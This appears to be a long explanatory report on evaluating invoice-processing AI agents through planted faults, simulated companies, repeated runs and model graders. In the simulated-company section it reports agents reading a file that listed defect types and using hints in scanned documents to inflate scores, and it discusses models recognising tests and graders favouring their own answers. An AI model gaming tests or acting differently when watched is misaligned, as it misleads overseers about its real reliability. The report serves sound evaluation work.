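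Varying the severity of the planted errors gives some protection. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants subtle, clear and blatant errors in scientific papers, and spreads them over several copies so that no copy has an unnatural number of errors. For invoices, the evaluator could plant prices 1%, 10% and 100% above the tolerance. If the agent catches all the blatant errors but few of the subtle ones, its overall detection rate depends mostly on how many of each the evaluator planted.

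The planted labels can also be wrong. Mahmud found that 6 of the original 120 "buggy" designs behaved the same as the correct version and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the missed bugs. An evaluator would make the same mistake by planting an 8% price increase for a supplier with a 10% tolerance, and the agent's correct release would count as a miss. *When Facts Change* checks each answer by computing it with two separate programs, but this can't catch an error in the generator they share.

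An agent may also find a real fault that was already there before the test faults were planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors in documents and counted every such discovery as a false alarm, because its answer key contains only the planted errors. Planted faults are therefore a good way to measure the share of faults an agent catches, but a poor way to count its false alarms.

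### Simulated companies with a hidden answer key

Researchers can also create a fictional company instead of adding cases to a real queue. They write its policies, fill its databases with orders and receipts, and have a program work out the right decisions. The agent gets the kinds of tools it would have in an office but never sees the answers. Some of these benchmarks also test whether the agent avoids actions it shouldn't take. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which simulates the finance office of a construction firm, checks for forbidden changes to the records as well as expected ones, and requires agents to leave payments for a person to release.

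**Three-way matching.** In one *AGIBenchmark* task, an agent must match six invoices to their orders and receipts. Ten of 15 open-weight models completed it. When a goods receipt was corrected during the task, six of those ten failed, and the other five models still did not succeed. Each model ran once under each condition, so some of the failures may be chance. But six models failed only with the correction and none succeeded only with it, which suggests that the correction itself caused difficulty. The models were small enough to run on single machines, and larger ones might do better.

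**Invoice screening.** In the invoice task of *AppSci-Bench*, a model interviews a simulated customer to learn the rules and builds an agent three separate times. Only the lowest of the three scores counts for each of the 60 invoices. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in one setup and 26% in another that also told it to improve its agent using its own tests. That instruction made no detectable difference across the benchmark's seven tasks, so the gap may mostly reflect variation between builds. Two people who built agents using Claude Code each scored 99% in a single attempt.

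Screening these invoices is apparently easy for an agent whose builder understands the rule, but getting the rule from the customer is harder. Across the benchmark's tasks, the human builders obtained 83% of the requirements and the best model obtained 65%. Reviewing contracts against company policy was also harder. The two human-built agents scored 43% and 66% on it, and those built by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 35%.

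**Approval decisions.** *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) simulates a company where finance, legal and procurement agents rule on requests. A language model extracted 290 rules from GitLab's public handbook and the EU's data-protection law. For each test, a program chooses one or more rules, writes a request that triggers them, and adds rules that look relevant but don't apply. It may also leave out a fact or a required document, and the agent should notice the omission. A second program computes the correct decision.

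To pass, an agent must give the right decision, cite the right rules and flag missing information. The best model on the 80 single-step requests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, passed 80% of them. On the requests with several stages, of which there were only 20, the best result was 40%, by GPT-5-mini. The drop partly reflects the scoring, because an agent that fails one stage also fails all the later ones. It may still be realistic for an office where each department relies on the previous one.

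**Checking a year's accounts.** Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, generate a year of invoices, accounts and tax filings for a fictional Brazilian company, plant defects, and recalculate everything that depends on them so the books stay consistent. They score agents in money, where a missed defect costs the expected legal penalty and a false alarm costs 250 reais of staff time.

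Conventional software did better than the agents. With clean scanned documents, the best agent's errors cost an average of 5,699 reais per company, against 108 for a strong set of fixed rules. With noisy scans, the agent's errors cost 5,986 reais and the rules' errors cost 4,937. When a later version added an agent's findings to those of the rules, the agent contributed 9 real defects and 123 false alarms. A cheaper arrangement used the same model only to transcribe the scanned pages and left the judgments to the rules.

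The comparison favours rules because a program can usually find defects that a program planted. The Theodoros acknowledge that someone could, in principle, write a rule for every defect their software missed. The consultant's 40 missing hours would be much harder for a program to plant, so simulated companies mostly test agents on the cases where real companies need them least.

The Theodoros also report that clues to the answers spoiled some of their earlier results. In the first version, agents could open a file that listed the types of defect in the company's books, and most of the runs they audited had read it. In the second, agents could get a hint that a defect was present from the set of scanned documents. An agent that looked at the scans beat a simple rules program by 5,084 reais on noisy documents. After the researchers removed the hint, the agent trailed by 888 reais, a difference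 too small to distinguish from zero.

In a third apparent success, the agent beat the rules by 7,514 reais on a test in which some defects were reworded to see whether agents could understand language that the rules didn't cover. Most of its lead came from delivery stamps in a date format that the rules couldn't read, and without that problem the lead disappeared. Where the wording had changed in meaning, the agent found 20 of 45 defects. None of this would be visible from the total score alone, so evaluators should read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones.

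### From constructed tests to live work

A high score on one constructed test may not carry over even to another. In *AppSci-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own tests and used them to improve its agents. The agents' scores on those tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, but their scores on the benchmark's hidden cases rose by only 3.2. In one attempt on the invoice task, the score on the model's own tests rose by 54.9 points and the hidden score didn't change. Still, the two scores moved in the same direction in 10 of the 11 steps where both changed. A company's homemade tests may therefore be better at showing whether a new version has improved than at showing by how much, especially if the people who built the agent also wrote the tests.

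Agents can also fail differently on real work than they do on synthetic tests. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compared code that language models wrote for an artificial benchmark with code they wrote for real projects. On the benchmark, the most common failure was code that ran but gave the wrong result. In the real projects, the most common failure was code that tried to use something that didn't exist, which made up almost half of the errors. Fixing the failures found in a simulation could therefore leave the most common failure in live use unfixed.

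**Company practice is messier than simulated rules.** A simulation built from the outdated invoice procedure in *TRACE* would have marked the agent correct for breaking the current policy. Experts can catch some of these mismatches. Professional underwriters who reviewed the simulated tasks in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) at first accepted only 55% as realistic, partly because the same task made sense for some applicants but not for others. After revisions they accepted 88%, and the researchers kept only the accepted tasks. The 13 models they tested answered between 30% and about 90% correctly.

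Another approach is to take the answers from real records. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce the entries in an organisation's ledger. These answers reflect how the organisation books its transactions, but if a bookkeeper made a mistake, a model has to repeat it to be marked correct.

**A model may recognise the test.** It could then behave differently than it does at work, perhaps more carefully. Simulated data contains many clues. For example, the Theodoros' fictional companies all have tax numbers from a range reserved for synthetic data. To check for this effect, a company could take real invoices that reviewers have already labelled, copy them into the test system, and compare the agent's decisions there with its live ones. If the two sets of decisions differ more than those from repeated live runs do, something about the test system is affecting the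 agent. Faults planted in the live queue give fewer clues, as long as they have no obvious markers, such as invoice numbers ending in "TEST".

The most direct way to check planted faults is to compare them with natural ones, which requires a random review of live decisions. In the hypothetical company, a sample of 500 releases might contain five false ones. That implies between about 41 and 220 false releases a month, and a catch rate for natural faults between 61% and 90%. This range is slightly wider than the one from 50 planted faults, and the review takes about 83 hours, but the estimate doesn't assume that planted faults resemble real ones. The two ranges overlap heavily, so the company has no sign of a problem, though it could easily miss a difference of ten points. If the agent had caught all 50 planted faults, the interval would be 93% to 100%, and the company would have good reason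 to think the planted faults were too easy.

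## What repeated runs of the same case reveal

Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent can hold an invoice on one run and release it on the next. A company can use this variation to test its agent on real invoices without altering them or knowing the right answers. It runs the same case several times, in identical or reworded form, and measures how often the results agree.

### Ten runs of one invoice

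Suppose a supplier bills the company for 100 chairs at $206 each. The agreed price was $200, which is within tolerance, but the warehouse received only 90 chairs, so the agent should hold the invoice. The company runs the agent on it $K = 10$ times. For each thing it wants to compare, it calculates a *consistency score*:

$$C = \frac{\text{number of runs giving the most common answer}}{K}$$

| What the company compares | Results of the ten runs | C |
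|---|---|---|
| Decision | Hold 8, release 2 | 0.8 |
| Decision and reason code | Hold for missing goods 6, hold for price 2, release 2 | 0.6 |
| Amount in dispute | $2,060 in 4, $2,000 in 2, $600 in 2, none in 2 | 0.4 |
| Sequence of tool calls | Most common sequence in 3 | 0.3 |

The lower rows can matter, since two of the eight holds would lead a clerk to dispute the price when the real problem is ten missing chairs. The different tool sequences may be harmless, for instance if the runs differ in whether they open the receipt or the order first.

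As with the reordered invoices, the disagreement means that at least two of the ten runs were wrong. Over many cases, the share of correct runs can't exceed the average C. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 synthetic compliance and data-quality cases. The average C for decisions was about 95% for Terra and 94% for Sonnet. If each case has one right decision, the share of correct runs was no higher than that for either model.

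The agents' steps varied far more. The average C for the tools used, their inputs and the data returned was only 52% for Terra and 45% for Sonnet. In one case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. But one run searched the history of earlier fixes with a slightly different term and found nothing, while the others found a record of 50 similar cases. A payment agent could make the same mistake when searching for duplicates, and comparing only the decisions would not reveal it.

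All the runs must start from the same records. If the first run posts the invoice, the second may find that posting in its duplicate search and correctly hold the invoice. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) therefore recommends resetting any simulated records between runs and stating whether the tools return live or frozen data.

High agreement between runs can also come from a sampling setting. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) at first got identical tool sequences from Gemini 3 Pro in more than 99% of runs. The service did not fully apply the requested temperature, which controls randomness, unless the request included a second sampling setting. After Mehta added that setting, the model averaged 3.2 different sequences in ten runs.

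Some measures also depend on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that all $K$ runs agree is $0.9^K + 0.1^K$, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A company comparing two agents should therefore use the same $K$ for both, or measure the share of pairs of runs that disagree, because the expected value of that share doesn't depend on $K$. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) suggests this pairwise measure. For the decisions on the chair invoice, 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 36%.

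Repeated runs are also useful on constructed tests with known answers. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four recent models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks. On the 25 tasks that involved talking to a simulated employee, Grok 4.7 completed 22 at least once but none in all eight attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol completed only 14 at least once, but it completed five of those in all eight attempts. A company that ran each task once could easily miss this difference.

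### Random and systematic errors

*Self-consistency*, also called majority voting, means sampling several answers from a model and returning the most common one. It assumes that correct answers will match and wrong ones will differ from each other. This is plausible for an amount, since a guessing agent could produce a different figure on each run. But a choice between holding and releasing has only one wrong answer, so agreement is informative only if the agent's mistakes vary from run to run.

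Suppose two agents each make the right decision 90% of the time. The first has an independent 10% chance of error on every run of every invoice. Three runs of the same invoice are all correct with probability $0.9^3 = 72.9\%$ and all wrong with probability $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$, so when they agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. The second agent is always right on 90% of invoices and always wrong on the other 10%. Its runs agree on every invoice, and 10% of those unanimous decisions are wrong no matter how many runs the company adds. Disagreements between runs show the company that the first agent makes random errors, but the company can't tell the second agent from a perfect one by comparing its runs.

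Real agents fall somewhere in between, and systematic errors have ordinary causes. The agent in the *TRACE* example had an outdated approval threshold in its instructions and would probably have applied it on every run.

In one *Bank-World* task, the agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners, one of whom had also been assigned an unpaid $275 debt to the partnership. Gemini 4 Argon got the division wrong in all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 in seven of eight. All 15 failed attempts made exactly the same payments, which gave one partner $165 too much, as if the agent had left out the $275. When C is calculated by comparing the payment amounts, Gemini scores 1, the same as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which were right every time. Grok scores 0.875, and a majority vote would have discarded its only correct attempt.

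Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's remaining errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else about the model. On all five question sets and at both sizes, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and on that set voting recovered about a quarter of the possible improvement either way. Reasoning is therefore still worth using, but repeated runs may be less likely to expose the errors that remain.

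### Consistent errors on financial questions

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) of the investment company Vanguard measured how many errors on financial questions are systematic. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, an exam for market technicians, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables.

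Each observation compares a model's answer to the original question with its answers to three variants of one kind. There were ten kinds of variant:

- shuffled answer options, new option labels, or reworded wrong options
- a paraphrase, or a translation into another language
- extra context that was true, or extra text that was irrelevant
- swapped conditions where the order shouldn't matter, or a negated question
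- different instructions about how to reason

This produced 23,170 observations across several combinations of models for writing and checking the variants. The observations are not independent, because one hard question can appear in many of them.

The study's consistency score runs from 0 to 1 but differs from C. Its default version for multiple-choice questions is $1 - H/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of answers and $H$ is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Four identical answers score 1. The researchers counted scores of 0.8 or higher as consistent.

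| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| Total | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were consistent, so a filter that accepts only consistent answers lets most of the errors through. The filter keeps 89.7% of the items and cuts the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

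In the same table, an inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. Someone who checked only the inconsistent tenth of the items would have found 40% of the errors, so inconsistency is a good reason to review a case. They would have missed the other 60%, because those answers were wrong but consistent, so consistency alone is a poor reason to skip review.

If the payment agent's 9,500 releases followed these proportions, repeated runs would flag about 975 of them, including 38 of the 95 false releases. The other 57 false releases would look reliable. But results on exam questions may not carry over to invoices, and they varied even among the four question sets. Consistent errors made up 48% of all errors on the first level of the CFA exam and 83% on FinQA. FinQA is probably the closest of the four to invoice work, so repeated runs may miss more than 57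 false releases. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the share of consistent errors on a small labelled sample before relying on consistency in a new setting.

In 77.7% of the 1,213 consistent errors, the wrong answer was the same in every variant. This was true of all the errors with shuffled options, new labels or reworded wrong options, but none of the 67 with irrelevant text. That result is odd because those 67 observations also scored at least 0.8. Excluding them raises the overall share to 82%.

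The study also reports that the share of consistent errors hardly changes as the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1, and treats this as evidence that the errors are deep-seated. But this stability is partly a result of how the score is calculated. When three of four multiple-choice answers match, the score is 0.59, and the next possible score is 1, so moving the threshold between those values can't reclassify any multiple-choice question with four readable answers.

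GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of their 4,264 shared items, and both consistently wrong on 159. If they had failed independently, they would have shared only about 45 errors. Some overlap is natural because hard questions are hard for everyone, but it still makes a second model's agreement weaker evidence than it looks. This also matters for panels of different graders.

Mistakes in an answer key would inflate all these figures, because a model that gave the right answer every time would be marked consistently wrong. Mehta found a related problem when reviewing consistent errors on hard questions in a different test. About 30% were correct answers that the scoring program had rejected for their wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

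A study of sorting work similar to office tasks found a similar mix of caught and missed errors. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 research records twice under the same conditions.

In a 2026 study, two runs agreed on 92% of the records. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, both runs kept 247, only one run kept 29, and both missed 40. Comparing the runs would lead a reviewer to the 29 records they disagreed on, but not to the 40 they both missed.

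### Older models, and agents with tools

How well agreement between runs predicts a correct answer varies a great deal between models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course had collected the answers, with 50 samples for each question. Ding calculated C for each set of 50 and correlated it with whether the most common answer was right. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rankings match.

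The models were GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, all of them old. The largest was the most consistent on the science questions, with an average C of 0.89, but was no more accurate than the middle one. When its C was at least 0.8, its most common answer was wrong 48% of the time, only slightly below its 52% error rate on all the science questions. In a small follow-up with newer Claude models, the correlation reached 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was 0.44 for the more consistent Claude Opus 4.7. A company therefore can't assume that a more consistent model is more accurate.

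Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 science questions, GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of the questions. Identical reruns would not have revealed this, which is a reason to include some reordered or reworded runs for invoices.

An agent's actions, as well as its answers, can vary between runs of the same case. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for documents, open them and submit an answer. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions across its ten runs of a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. Much of this gap exists because hard questions cause both errors and variation. That weakens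 the claim that inconsistency itself signals an error, but it matters less to a company that doesn't know which of its invoices are hard, because inconsistency can help identify them.

Mehta also compared agreement across runs with the agents' self-reported confidence, which three of the models gave as a number from 0 to 100 after each run. Agreement scored 65% to 74% at ranking failures as more doubtful than successes, and self-reported confidence scored 48% to 55%, where guessing would score 50%.

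*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a different result with other models in simulated household, app and shopping tasks. Stated confidence averaged 77% on the same kind of test, while counting different action sequences averaged 63%. Counting sequences is crude because one harmless extra step makes two runs count as different. The paper's proposed method finds points where several runs were in the same situation and compares what each did next. For example, if ten runs have all just read that 90 chairs arrived, and eight then hold the invoice while two check the price, 29 of the 45 pairs of runs agree, for a score of 0.64 at that point. Combining these scores over the whole task raised the average to 81%.

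Even this method reached only 64% to 72% on the shopping tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that the fixed order of searching, choosing and buying makes failed runs look alike. Invoice processing also follows a fixed procedure, so consistent steps may be weak evidence of success there.

### Withholding answers and correcting them

A company might use agreement between runs to withhold doubtful answers or to replace them with better ones. In Mehta's experiment, withholding worked much better. When three of the models answered only if three runs agreed, their accuracy rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, to 87% or 88%, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures imply that about seven in ten of the withheld answers were right, so reviewers would mostly be confirming correct answers.

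Majority voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Mehta contrasts this with gains of 5 to 17 points in the original work on self-consistency, which tested single answers rather than agents. Mehta suggests that an early wrong action commits an agent to a wrong path, so its errors repeat. Claude made 61% of its errors on questions where it had acted consistently, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1, which gained the most from voting.

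Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, explains why a signal can be excellent at finding errors and useless for fixing them. Suppose a system replaces an answer whenever agreement is low. The change in its accuracy is

$$\Delta = P(\text{wrong answer replaced by a right one}) - P(\text{right answer replaced by a wrong one})$$

Reliably detecting wrong answers does not improve results if the replacements are also wrong. In a test with a small model on 30 simulated household tasks, agreement across reworded prompts ranked a success above a failure 99% of the time. Yet the system that used this signal succeeded on the same 11 tasks as a single run, while making 4.6 times as many model calls.

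A test of such a correction system can also be too small to show whether the system works. In one of Sethi's tests, the model had got only four of 60 arithmetic problems wrong. A standard paired test needs at least six improvements, with no answers made worse, to reach statistical significance, so even fixing all four errors would not have been a significant result. The payment company would have the same problem with its sample of 500 releases, of which about five were false. To find out whether repeated runs correct false releases, it would need a larger sample or one to which reviewers had added known errors.

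## Using another model, or several, as the grader

Repeated runs can't expose an error that an agent makes every time, but a second model might. If the agent always overlooks the goods receipt for the 100 chairs, a model that reads the receipt may detect that ten are missing. A *model grader* is a language model that judges whether another model's work is correct. It could check all 9,500 releases in a month, which people don't have time to do. But the grader has no answer key either, so the company needs a way to measure how often the grader is right.

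### What the grader needs to see

Suppose the agent has released the chair invoice. The company gives the grader the case (the invoice, order and receipt), the payment policy, the run record, the agent's decision and a *rubric*, a list of what to check. For this invoice, the rubric might include whether the quantities match the receipt, whether the price is within tolerance and whether the agent searched for duplicates before posting. The grader answers each item, quotes the record that supports its answer, and returns a verdict of "right", "wrong" or "not enough information". Here the verdict should be "wrong", because the receipt lists 90 chairs.

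If the company leaves something out, the grader can't find the errors that depend on it.

| Missing from the prompt | An error the grader would overlook |
|---|---|
| Goods receipt | Paying for ten chairs that never arrived |
| Current policy | Skipping a required procurement review |
| Run record | Claiming a duplicate search that never happened |

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that standard grading templates have no place for the policy or the tool calls. In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give the cost. A grader given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same grader was also given the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

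Kumar and colleagues tested how well three graders could tell whether claims match their sources, with and without access to those sources. They scored each grader by averaging its *sensitivity*, the share of wrong items it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of right items it leaves unflagged. A grader that guesses would score 50%. The three graders scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the sources, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The graders' prices differed by a factor of ten or more, so a company would do better to give a cheap grader the sources than to use an expensive one without them.

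Giving the grader more source material doesn't always help. In another of their tests, a grader given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full source. Replacing the source with a plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. For an invoice, attaching the right order matters more than attaching the supplier's whole file. These tests used summaries, questions and similar texts rather than payments. Most of the numerical predictions the researchers derived from their theory failed, so their measurements are more useful than the theory.

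Some companies also let the agent revise its work in response to the grader, which can make the work worse if the grader lacks the relevant material. On a test of following instructions, a model met 84% of the requirements at first, but only 70% after feedback from a grader that had not seen the task. A model told only to revise, with no feedback, met 87%.

Even a well-informed grader produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 95%, it flags 76 of the hypothetical company's 95 false releases, but also about 470 of the 9,405 correct ones. Only 14% of its 546 flags are right. Counting every flag as an error would give an error rate of 5.7%, when the true rate is 1%. The company also doesn't initially know the grader's sensitivity or specificity. Reviewers can correct the estimated error rate by labelling a small sample, as a later section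 explains.

### Grading without a reference answer

A grader's hardest task is judging whether a decision is correct without a correct answer to compare it with. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on finance. Professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, such as how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Six models answered all 200. Experts graded the 1,200 answers, and then five of the models graded them too.

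The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which grader and experts agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Like accuracy, plain agreement is misleading when errors are rare: a grader that approved all 9,500 releases would reach 99%, but its κ would be 0.

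Krumdick and colleagues split the results by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself. These are the ranges across the five graders when they marked one answer at a time:

| Reference supplied to the grader | κ where the grader's own answer was right | κ where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| The grader's own answer | 0.29 to 0.54 | 0.02 to 0.23 |
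| An expert's answer | 0.43 to 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.81 |

Without a reference, the graders agreed with experts mainly on questions the graders could answer themselves, and did little better than chance on the rest. Expert references fixed most of this on the same questions, so the low figures can't be due only to a different mix of right and wrong answers. The graders are old (GPT-4o was the strongest), and a current model would answer more of the questions. A smaller share of cases would then fall in the right-hand column, but the model wouldn't necessarily grade those cases any better.

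To grade an agent's decision on an invoice without a reference, a model has to work out the right decision itself. It can do this when the invoice bills for more than the 90 chairs listed on the receipt, but not when a consultant bills 100 hours after working 60, because it has the same records as the agent. A company can find out which kinds of invoice its grader judges reliably by having it decide a labelled sample before it sees the agent's decisions. If the grader often gets one kind wrong, its approval of the agent's decisions on that kind is weak evidence that they are correct.

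References help only if they are right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in a popular benchmark, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. Model-written references that people had verified worked almost as well as expert-written ones, with a κ of 0.61 against 0.69 on the questions where the two could be compared. Verifying a proposed decision should take less time than working one out from scratch, so this may be a quick way to build a small set of references.

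*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when 12 graders rated single answers without a reference, their ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. Scores from a payment grader are hard to act on if most releases get 8 out of 10. It is probably better to ask the grader a yes-or-no question, such as whether the quantities match.

### Graders that favour their own answers

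A company that uses the same model as agent and grader may miss more errors. On average, the graders in the finance study passed more wrong answers when the answers were their own. Researchers call this *self-preference*, although some of the effect is unrelated to who wrote the answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model gives wrong answers to questions it finds hard, and is likely to misjudge answers to those questions whoever wrote them. They therefore took questions on which the grader had given a worse answer than a rival, and replaced the grader's answer with an equally bad one from a third model. If the grader preferred its own bad answer to the rival's more often than it preferred the third model's, the difference was genuine self-preference.

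On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35%, of which 6.5 percentage points remained after the comparison. The bias disappeared for a smaller Llama model, while Gemma 2 kept about half of its bias on a test of open-ended answers. About half of the results that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced from earlier papers lost statistical significance. Self-preference therefore seems to be real but smaller than many studies suggest.

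The size of a grader's self-preference also depends on how it is measured. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested current graders on medical answers. The GPT model Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other graders did, but it still ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers because it graded those even more strictly.

A payment grader judges one answer rather than choosing between two, so the company needs to know whether it passes more false releases when the agent uses the same model as the grader. To test this, the company can plant faults in a set of invoices and run two agents on them, one using the grader's model and the other using a different model. It then compares how often the grader passes each agent's false releases. If both agents missed the faults in the same invoices, the comparison also controls for invoice difficulty.

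### Better rubrics

Graders can disagree because the rubric is vague. They may interpret "Did the agent investigate properly?" differently, but they can answer "Did the agent open the goods receipt before it released the invoice?" by checking the run record.

In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) tested this on 92 runs in which agents turned design files into working web pages. Three graders scored each run, first with rubrics written by a language model and then with rubrics written by experienced engineers. The engineers' rubrics referred to events a grader could find in the transcript, such as whether the agent saved the design's standard colours and fonts before building the page. Average agreement between pairs of graders (κ) rose from 0.46 with the model's rubrics to 0.60 with the engineers'.

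That κ measures whether the graders agree with each other, not whether they agree with experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the rubrics of three benchmarks without access to human labels. Five graders then agreed with each other more often, but agreed with people no more than before. A clearer rubric can lead every grader to the same misreading. If the company's rubric reads "release anything within the 10% tolerance" and doesn't mention missing goods, all the graders may approve the chair invoice.

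The same problem affects repeated grading. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. Expert-written rubrics are still useful, particularly because experts know about exceptions that a language model would have to guess. But the company has to compare the grader's verdicts with human ones to find out whether a new rubric made them more accurate.

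### Nine graders and about two votes

If one grader is unreliable, a company could ask several and take the majority verdict. The case for this goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each juror is right more than half the time and they err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the jury grows.

Language models don't err independently. To measure this, an evaluator marks each grader's verdict on each item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and calculates the correlation between every pair of graders. Call the average correlation $\varphi$. If each of $k$ graders has error variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average error is

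$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\varphi\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left(1 + (k-1)\varphi\right)$$

The first term comes from the graders individually and the second from what they share. Independent graders have $\varphi = 0$, and $n$ of them would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine graders with $\varphi = 0.391$ provide $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 9 / 4.128$, or 2.18, effective votes. Five graders with the same correlation provide 1.95, and an unlimited number would provide 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

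The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026), which tested nine models from seven families as graders. In the main test, the models decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli repeated the test on SNLI, which sets the same task, on AlphaNLI, which asks which of two explanations is more plausible, and on RewardBench, which asks which of two answers is better.

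The study also simulated how well the vote would have done if each grader had kept its own error rates but erred independently.

| Dataset | Best single grader | Vote of nine | Nine independent graders | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

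The nine graders' vote was 7 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a vote among independent graders would have been. It matched the best single grader on MNLI and did worse than the best grader on the other three datasets. But a company needs labels to know which grader is best, and a panel gives some protection against picking a poor one. On MNLI, the graders averaged about 67.5% accuracy, so the vote beat a randomly chosen grader by 4.5 points on average.

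All nine graders gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 290 of those answers (90.9%) were right. If the graders' errors had been independent, more than 99.9% would have been right. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one grader dissented.

The items may be part of the problem, since many of them also divided the human labellers, and the most common answer isn't always the only defensible one. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders provided only 2.67 effective votes. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the result on MNLI, and asking the graders to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs.

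*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar result with rubrics. On health questions that one cheaper type of grader had marked wrongly, three language models repeated its error in 56% of their verdicts, compared with the 28% expected if their errors were independent. The median verdict of the three never beat the most accurate single grader.

A company can't calculate $\varphi$ from the verdicts alone, because it has to know which ones are wrong. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 labelled items, but Kohli's graders were wrong on about a third of those items. If payment graders are wrong on 5% of invoices, 200 labelled invoices will include about ten errors per grader, which is too few for a useful estimate of $\varphi$.

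It may be possible to find some shared errors without labels. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, assign each panel verdict a risk score from three signals:

- how close the panel's estimated preference is to an even split
- how poorly each grader's confidence matches a prediction from the other graders
- how much the verdicts change when the evaluator swaps the order of the answers or changes the rubric

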